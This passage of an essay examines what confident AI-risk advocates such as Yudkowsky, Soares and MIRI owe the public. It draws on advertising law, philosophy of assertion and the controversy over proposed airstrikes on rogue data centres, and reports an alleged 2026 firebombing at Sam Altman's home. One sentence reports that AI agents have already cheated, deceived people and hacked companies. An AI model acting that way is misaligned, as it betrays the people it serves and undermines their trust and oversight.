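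On this point, Yudkowsky and Soares resemble the company more than the scientists, because they wrote both the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the thesis sentence that qualifies it. They can't blame anyone else for simplifying their claim, whereas a researcher can if a newspaper turns their hedged paper into a prophecy. The earlier argument for judging a text by what its audience takes from it is close to the FTC's rule, and the experiments on headlines and caveats suggest that this rule reflects how people read.

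### Applying the rules to AI warnings

The FTC requires an advertiser who implies that science has established a claim to have enough evidence to satisfy the relevant specialists. If anyone applied this rule literally to statements about AI, no unhedged forecast about superintelligence could meet it, and neither could Marcus's headline that AI is not going to kill all humans. Presenting such a claim as an opinion might not help, because the FTC generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact.

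The standard makes sense for juice, because a company can run a trial before it advertises and the delay harms nobody. Someone warning about superintelligence can't run an equivalent trial, and if the warning is right, waiting for proof would be fatal. The FTC makes some allowance for this kind of problem when an advertiser claims that a product works but doesn't imply scientific proof. It considers how easy the evidence would be to obtain, how much good a true claim would do and how much harm a false one would do. Those factors would favour a warning of extinction more than a health claim for juice, though a false warning could also do harm if it led governments to ban a useful technology.

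US courts let the government ban misleading advertising entirely, but the First Amendment protects political speech much more strongly. A book that argues for a worldwide ban on superintelligence is political speech, even though its publisher sells it for money. Dimmock doesn't support restricting such a book, because the Education Act restricted what schools could promote, and Gore remained free to say what he liked elsewhere.

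The approach in Dimmock would be hard to repeat for AI, because the judge had a report that both sides accepted for the hearing, and specialists in AI risk have no such text. The survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 5% for an outcome as bad as extinction is a poor substitute, since a median can conceal enormous disagreement. If a judge used it as the yardstick, both the title of the MIRI book and a confident statement that there is no danger would count as "errors".

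The lack of a consensus on superintelligence matters more because the predicted event hasn't happened, so a judge has neither an outcome nor an agreed forecast to check a claim against. The L'Aquila prosecutors could name 29 victims, and POM Wonderful's critics could point to finished trials. The judge in Dimmock could assess a claim about Manhattan flooding in the distant future only because he could compare it with the IPCC's forecast.

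L'Aquila is the case people are most likely to misuse, because the courts convicted De Bernardinis for reassuring the public, not for alarming it. If he had told everyone to sleep outside and no earthquake had come, nobody would have died and there would have been no manslaughter trial. The closest parallel in AI would be an executive who tells the public there is no danger while the company's own researchers fear a catastrophe, which is roughly what Coxon alleges. Even then, the Italian test of causation would be very hard to meet. People in L'Aquila could protect themselves by leaving their houses, so a court could ask whether a particular person had stayed inside because of the interview. Individuals could not escape a superintelligence that way, so a court would have to find that, without the reassurance, voters and governments would have stopped the company in time.

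## What do advocates owe the public when they speak with confidence?

US law leaves Yudkowsky and Soares almost entirely free to tell the public that superintelligence will kill everyone, so what they owe their readers is mainly a moral question. Part of the answer comes from philosophers of language, who have long argued about what obligations a speaker takes on by asserting something.

### What a flat claim commits a speaker to

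Timothy Williamson first argued in 1996 that one must assert something only if one knows it. As evidence, he noted that people often reply to a claim with "How do you know?", and the speaker can't answer that they never claimed to know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* explains that listeners normally take a speaker who then says "I think so" or "probably" to be retreating to a weaker claim. Williamson also used lotteries as evidence. Suppose the organisers have drawn one winning ticket from a million but haven't announced it. A friend who tells you flatly that your ticket lost has said something improper, even though the chance of being right is 999,999 in a million. The friend can properly say only that it almost certainly lost.

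By this rule, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to know that "everyone dies" to say it. High confidence isn't enough, and it is hard to see how anyone could know it today. Gary Marcus's flat denial breaks the rule too. The book's website explains that the title doesn't express complete certainty, which looks like a retreat, though perhaps a small one, since most philosophers think people can know things without being completely certain.

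Smith (2022) compares Williamson's rule with a more lenient one, under which speakers must assert only what they justifiably believe. Under the lenient rule, a speaker who had good evidence but turned out to be wrong has done nothing improper. Whether the title is acceptable then depends on how good the evidence is, which specialists were already arguing about.

Other philosophers define assertion by what the speaker owes afterwards. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, distinguishes two versions. Charles Sanders Peirce compared asserting something to swearing an affidavit, because the speaker accepts a penalty if the claim is false. Robert Brandom holds that the speaker licenses listeners to repeat the claim and undertakes to defend it if challenged. A listener who repeats it can refer challengers back to the original speaker. Shapiro finds Brandom's version easier to defend.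 Brandom's version fits the case of someone who tells a friend that AI will kill everyone and points to the book when the friend asks why.

John MacFarlane (2005) combines several of these ideas. On his account, anyone who asserts a claim commits to withdrawing it if someone shows it is untrue, giving grounds for it if properly challenged, and accepting responsibility if others act on it and it proves untrue.

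The first commitment is to retract, which means publicly withdrawing or correcting an earlier claim. It has little force for a forecast of extinction, because nobody can show that the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is untrue until somebody builds superintelligence. Giving grounds therefore matters more than usual, and they have done so at length in the book and its online supplement. The commitment to accept responsibility applies to both sides. If governments banned superintelligence because of the book and its thesis was false, Yudkowsky and Soares would share the blame for any cures that arrived decades late. If the thesis was true and governments did nothing because Marcus or Steven Pinker had reassured them, those sceptics would share the blame.

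### Being effective and being honest

Warning the public about a scientific risk is harder because people can't easily judge the grounds for the warning. In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider told Discover magazine that he and his colleagues were in a "double ethical bind". As scientists they owed the public the whole truth, including every doubt, but they also wanted to prevent a disaster, and for that they needed press coverage, which called for dramatic statements and few doubts. Schneider said no formula could solve this, and each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest. He added that he hoped this meant being both. Critics often left out that last sentence when they quoted him, which made him seem to recommend exaggeration.

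Schneider's hope doesn't help someone who finds that the honest version persuades fewer people. His advice to back up short statements with longer ones was more useful, because someone who heard a sound bite could then find an article, and someone who read the article could find a book that discussed the doubts. The conflict may also be milder than he feared, since the studies of health news found no sign that cautious press releases got less coverage.

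In *Scientific Testimony* (2022), the philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposes a more definite rule, that experts who address the public should, whenever feasible, say something about what kind of evidence they have and how strong it is. Yudkowsky and Soares do a little of this when they state their thesis and then call it an extrapolation from present knowledge. Gerken also argues that experts who speak outside their own field should say so if listeners are likely to take them for experts on the subject. That would cover Yudkowsky's advice on how to enforce a treaty, as well as an AI researcher's forecast of how a war between people and machines would go, which Marcus complained about.

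In *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018), the Cambridge philosopher Stephen John challenges simple rules of this kind, arguing against treating transparency, openness, sincerity and honesty as general duties of scientists. Many people have a false picture of how science works, he argues, so seeing how scientists really behave can destroy well-placed trust. His main example is the 2009 leak of climate scientists' private emails. He objects to a duty of sincerity because the public needs to learn what a field has established by its usual high standards, and one scientist's private conviction may go well beyond that.

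John's argument against openness works best for a field with a well-earned consensus, which specialists in AI risk don't have. His argument against relying on sincerity applies to them more directly, because their private convictions differ so much.

### MIRI's published rules

In 2024 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of technical research, and in May its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, published a strategy to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic. She rejected the advice, arguing that other organisations already do the diplomatic work, that audiences know when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message will lead governments to take such drastic measures.

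All three reasons concern effectiveness. MIRI is in Schneider's bind like everyone else, but it thinks the honest message is also the most effective one. That belief is convenient, and nobody will know how firmly MIRI puts honesty first unless its audience research shows that blunt messages fail. MIRI has done some of this research. Howe reports in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that staff disagreed about how audiences would respond and began testing messages to find out.

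In *Communications in Hard Mode* (Howe 2024), Mitchell Howe of MIRI's communications team lists the rules that the team tries to follow. Some are mainly about political tactics. MIRI doesn't ask for more than it thinks necessary in the hope of a compromise, so readers can take its call for an international halt that might last decades as what it wants. It also avoids crowd-pleasing language, partisan remarks and plans that depend on a long chain of other people's reactions.

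The table compares MIRI's rules and strategy with seven duties that a confident advocate might owe the public.

| Candidate duty | What MIRI's rules and strategy contain |
|---|---|
| Say only what you believe | Don't say things MIRI doesn't believe; don't conceal intentions |
| Match confidence to evidence | Sound as alarmed as the situation warrants and no more; express uncertainty; label conjectures |
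| Keep conditions findable | An online reference for the detail that a popular book has to omit |
| Disclose that experts disagree | No rule |
| Say what would change your mind | Discussions with technical audiences, but no stated test |
| Correct errors as prominently as you made them | Staff own their errors as individuals; no rule about prominence |
| Foresee dangerous readings | Act only if the main reactions are likely to help |

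Howe admits that the standards were so high that the team published disappointingly little in 2024. In the recap, he says MIRI planned to err in the opposite direction in 2025 and speak in time even when it wasn't fully satisfied with the wording. This is understandable in people who think time is short. But conditions and hedges are matters of wording, so a team in a hurry can easily lose them.

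### Belief and evidence

Even critics of the book mostly accept that Yudkowsky and Soares believe what they say. Requiring sincerity protects readers from liars but not from people who are sincerely mistaken. Bernardo De Bernardinis may well have believed that the tremors in L'Aquila were a good sign when he said so on television. That requirement can also be too strict, since a spokesperson who privately doubts an official flood forecast should still read it out.

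Advocates would protect readers better by matching their confidence to the evidence than by only showing which parts of their argument have more support, but outsiders can't easily check whether confidence matches evidence. Experts look at much the same evidence and estimate the risk from AI at anything from 1% to 99%, and each could say in good faith that their level of alarm is warranted. Outsiders can more easily check whether advocates show which parts of their argument have more support. AI agents have already cheated, deceived people and hacked other companies, but nobody has seen one try to take over the world. A writer who describes both in the same tone hides that difference in evidence.

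Howe's own post presents a conjecture as a fact. He writes that MIRI is barely in the business of persuasion because it is showing people the facts as it understands them, and he gives three examples: water flows downhill, a large enough pile of enriched uranium goes critical, and powerful AIs made with existing methods "will pursue goals incompatible with our survival". Physicists have repeatedly confirmed the first two. The third is a forecast about systems that nobody has built, and MIRI's rules call for labeling conjectures.

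Howe also argues that careful writers may need a blunt tone because readers, used to marketing, discount lively writing and look for hidden motives. If readers hear "will" as "may well", a writer who thinks disaster is 95% likely and says "probably" will convey a much lower figure. Nobody knows how much each reader discounts, but a writer who states the 95% doesn't have to guess. The experiments on public trust suggest that expressing uncertainty in numbers reduces trust in a speaker only slightly.

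### Conditions and disagreement

MIRI's 2024 strategy lists a short book for general audiences and a detailed online reference for the complexity that the book would have to omit, much as Schneider advised. But an advocate's duty has to require more than keeping conditions findable, since an author could do that with a web page that hardly anyone visits, and less than repeating every condition in every sentence, which would make a warning unreadable.

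One reasonable standard is that authors state the main conditions on a claim wherever they have a full sentence to do it in. By that standard, the book's title is excusable, but the last lines of the TIME article and the statement on the book's website that everyone dies if companies reach superintelligence are not, because both could easily have included "with anything like today's methods".

A long exchange under Howe's post concerned whether MIRI should disclose expert disagreement. A commenter called Seth argued that MIRI was damaging its credibility by saying, in effect, "if we build it we all die". He thought it would be more reasonable and more effective to say that alignment might be very difficult, so nobody should build systems smarter than people without a very sound case that they are safe.

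A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that the short claim requires only that companies are on course to build superintelligence before they solve alignment, whether or not alignment is hard. The employee thought this very likely given how companies now divide their resources, but conceded that the claim would be false if AI systems turned out to be aligned by default. Seth answered that companies would probably take the problem more seriously once they had a capable agent. Their disagreement is close to the dispute over Shlegeris's missing premise.

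They then argued about whose opinion MIRI should report. Seth said that some genuine experts publicly think AI will be easy to control, though he strongly disagrees with them. He suggested saying that some experts put the danger at 99% and others at 1%, so collectively we don't know. That comes to roughly a 50% chance of everyone dying, which he thought was alarming enough. He added that someone who gives only their own estimate is a less trustworthy guide for the public.

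The employee said that MIRI had never claimed to speak for anyone else and was one voice among many. He or she argued that promising to stay in line with the consensus might force MIRI to argue against its own beliefs, and that it would be dishonest for its leaders, who are famously sure, to say "we're really not sure". Seth replied that by "we" he meant humanity, and that he had never asked MIRI to represent a consensus, only to mention that experts hold many different views. He also admitted that he had probably exaggerated MIRI's claims, and that he hadn't seen Yudkowsky use a figure like 99.9% for some time.

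Seth's final request is hard to refuse. "We think this will kill everyone, and many experts disagree" is true, honest and short, and it lets MIRI keep its own view. The employee had good reasons not to replace MIRI's estimate with the range, but they aren't reasons to avoid mentioning both. The employee said that MIRI's drafts already cited experts with lower estimates, so a rule requiring this would require little change from MIRI.

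However, a range of opinion is less neutral than Seth assumed. Averaging 99% and 1% gives 50%, but the median in the large survey of AI researchers was 5%. The choice of experts changes the answer tenfold, so an honest advocate would have to say who they are. Disclosing disagreement can also mislead. Tobacco companies spent decades telling smokers that scientists were still arguing about whether smoking caused cancer. A reader who hears that experts disagree about AI may likewise conclude that it is safe to wait.

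### Changing one's mind in public

Advocates should say what would change their minds, so that others can hold them to their word. Duleba comes close to accepting this duty when she writes that discussions with very technical audiences are important for "putting ourselves on trial". But a trial requires some finding that would count against the advocates' claims, and neither the strategy nor Howe's rules include one. Duleba promises to keep updating the strategy, but that doesn't commit her to updating the thesis.

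Yudkowsky and Soares could object that the decisive evidence will come too late to use. That is a good reason not to demand a decisive test, but weaker evidence can come earlier. They could say, for example, how much their estimate would fall if researchers learned to predict from a network's internals when the next model would cheat. Their one-year review was a welcome attempt to score themselves, but they chose what to score after the events.

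Advocates often can't fully meet the duty to correct errors as prominently as they made them. They can't make newspapers cover a correction, and they can't take back a title that readers have already seen. But they control their own websites, later editions and interviews, and can correct a claim there each time the subject comes up. They should also say what was wrong. Yudkowsky's notice disowning everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier is easy to find, but it doesn't identify which forecasts failed.

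Howe says MIRI's move towards personal bylines will let staff experiment while owning their errors as individuals. This is fair to colleagues who disagree with a post. But many people who read a MIRI claim won't follow the individual who wrote it, so MIRI should correct important errors itself.

### The duty to warn

Every duty so far gives an advocate a reason to say less or to speak more cautiously. But someone who thinks disaster is likely also has a duty to make people understand that, and hedging can get in the way. An engineer might think a bridge will probably collapse under the next heavy lorry, but tell the council only that there "may be some risk". That isn't false, but the council will think the danger is small and leave the bridge open.

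The earlier penalty, which squares the gap between what an author believes and what readers take from the text, can vary greatly with the wording. Suppose an author believes that the chance of disaster is 90%. If readers take a flat "will" to mean 95%, the penalty is (0.95 − 0.90)², or 0.0025. If they take "could" to mean 20%, it is (0.20 − 0.90)², or 0.49, which is almost 200 times as much. The cautious wording is therefore much more misleading for this author. For an author who believes the chance is 20%, "will" is the more misleading word, so advice to hedge more can't be right for everyone.

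Silence can harm people as well. Duleba says that many people at more diplomatic organisations agree with MIRI in private but soften their message in public. Outsiders can't easily check this testimony, or Coxon's like it about AI companies. If it is true, voters are choosing policies without knowing what the people closest to the technology expect. In TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that people outside the industry often respond to the danger by saying that maybe nobody should build such an AI. He thought that anyone who reacted so sensibly deserved to hear how bad the situation was, which is a reason for candour whether or not candour works.

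According to *Norms of Assertion*, all sides in the debate over Williamson's rule accept that a speaker may break it when someone's life is at stake. A person who smells smoke may shout "Fire!" without knowing that there is one. But the people in the building can check for themselves within a minute, and little is lost if the shout was wrong. A campaign about superintelligence lasts for years and asks governments to give up a valuable technology. If its leaders claimed more than they could support, their audience could no longer tell a good warning from a bad one. MIRI doesn't ask for this exception, and its rules forbid arguments that it knows to be weak.

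The duty to warn applies to MIRI's critics too. Soares complains that critics attack the book's overconfidence without saying that the present course is unacceptable. He has a point, because if a critic thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone but says only that the book is overconfident, readers will probably guess a much lower figure. If we judge the book's title by what readers take from it, we should judge its reviews the same way.

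The complaint that critics don't disclose their own alarm doesn't fit all of them. Buck Shlegeris and Neel Nanda both said clearly that they take the danger seriously. The founders of Mechanize don't think the present course is unacceptable, so they have no alarm to disclose. The complaint also doesn't rebut the charge of overconfidence, which could be correct even if every critic had ignored the danger. But critics who are alarmed themselves should say so in the same article as their criticism.

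### Rogue data centres

A passage near the end of Yudkowsky's TIME article is the hardest test of these duties. The worldwide ban he proposed had no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would track all sales of GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI, and cap computing power, lowering the cap over time. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of these chips, he wrote, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted them to put preventing extinction from AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

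Much of the press coverage was blunter than the article. Vice ran the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, and AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* opened by saying that we may have to bomb them to save humanity. Shapira remembers the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen seizing on the word "airstrikes" as proof that people worried about AI had become a violent movement.

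Yudkowsky answered within two days, in notes included in later copies of the article. He wrote that he had called for law and a treaty, that all law ultimately rests on force, and that he had learned from George Orwell not to hide a policy's consequences behind euphemisms. He distinguished lawful from unlawful force and said he didn't endorse, for example, shooting a city councillor over a bad planning law. He said governments should be willing to bomb a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, but denied proposing a nuclear first strike. He conceded that attacking a country that had never signed the treaty would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 strike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

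He is right that the article doesn't call for private violence or for using nuclear weapons first. He is less convincing when he says any plain reading makes this obvious, because he had to add "initiated by the other country" to explain the original line about nuclear risk. Vice's headline is harsh, but the article does rank the two dangers in that order, so a reader could reach that interpretation without having been lied to.

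The proposal also depends on how likely the data centre is to produce superintelligence, which Yudkowsky doesn't discuss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strike has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people, which gives 500 million expected deaths. Suppose also that the data centre, if left alone, has a 10% chance of producing superintelligence, which would have a 95% chance of killing all 8 billion people. Leaving it alone then gives 0.10 × 0.95 × 8 billion, or 760 million expected deaths, so the strike is the less deadly choice. If the 95% is 20% instead, leaving the data centre alone gives 160 million expected deaths, and the strike is the deadlier choice. The same is true if the 95% stands but the data centre has only a 1% chance of producing superintelligence, because leaving it alone then gives 76 million.

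So someone could accept everything Yudkowsky says about superintelligence and still oppose a particular strike. He writes in the same article that the important thresholds may not be obvious, which makes the risk from any one data centre very hard to estimate. These sums ignore future generations and deterrence. He argued in his second note that countries should announce in advance what would make them use force, because uncertainty about this helped to start both world wars.

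The dispute returned in April 2026. According to the authorities, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco at about 4 a.m. on 10 April and set a gate alight (Lozano and Oyekanmi, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, 2026). Less than an hour later, he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt. Police found a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction" and, the authorities say, advocated killing. In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. His lawyer blamed a mental health crisis and said he had publicly supported peaceful measures (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7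 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack "the logical outcome" of the book's title, in a post that The Verge quoted. The title doesn't support that conclusion. If everyone dies when *anyone* builds superintelligence, killing the head of one company achieves nothing, because another company will build it. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in TIME, writing that worried researchers keep working because they expect others to go on without them, so he wants a treaty that binds everyone.

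A text can also contribute to violence without implying it. In *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised the movement, said that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. In the same article, Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against conflating violent groups with people who want regulation or a pause. The suspect had posted 34 messages on the public forum of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI says none of them explicitly called for violence. He had also asked on the forum of another group, Stop AI, whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting after it told him yes.

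Nobody has shown that the TIME passage influenced him. The passages that news reports quote from his document discuss extinction in general terms, and many other people have warned of extinction, including Altman. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) notes that some people answered Krishnan by pointing out that AI executives had often said their technology could cause disaster. It also quotes Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk. He thinks blaming the AI safety community is inappropriate, but says that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme action, so preventing radicalisation has to be a continuing effort.

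Covarrubias's position seems right, and it suggests how far the duty to foresee dangerous readings should go. The duty can't require people to keep quiet about anything that might inspire an attack, because then nobody could warn of a serious danger. Yudkowsky was also right to mention the airstrikes. A proposed treaty is misleading if it doesn't say what happens to countries that break it, and voters are entitled to know what enforcing it could involve. But an author who calls for force can foresee that some readers will wonder who is supposed to use it, and can answer them with little effort.

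Yudkowsky did answer them, first in the notes he wrote after publication and again, three days after the attack, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky 2026), which returns to the difference between two kinds of violence. But the 2023 TIME article itself needed a sentence saying that only governments acting under law should use force and that nobody should attack the people who build AI, so that readers who saw the word "airstrike" would have seen that too.
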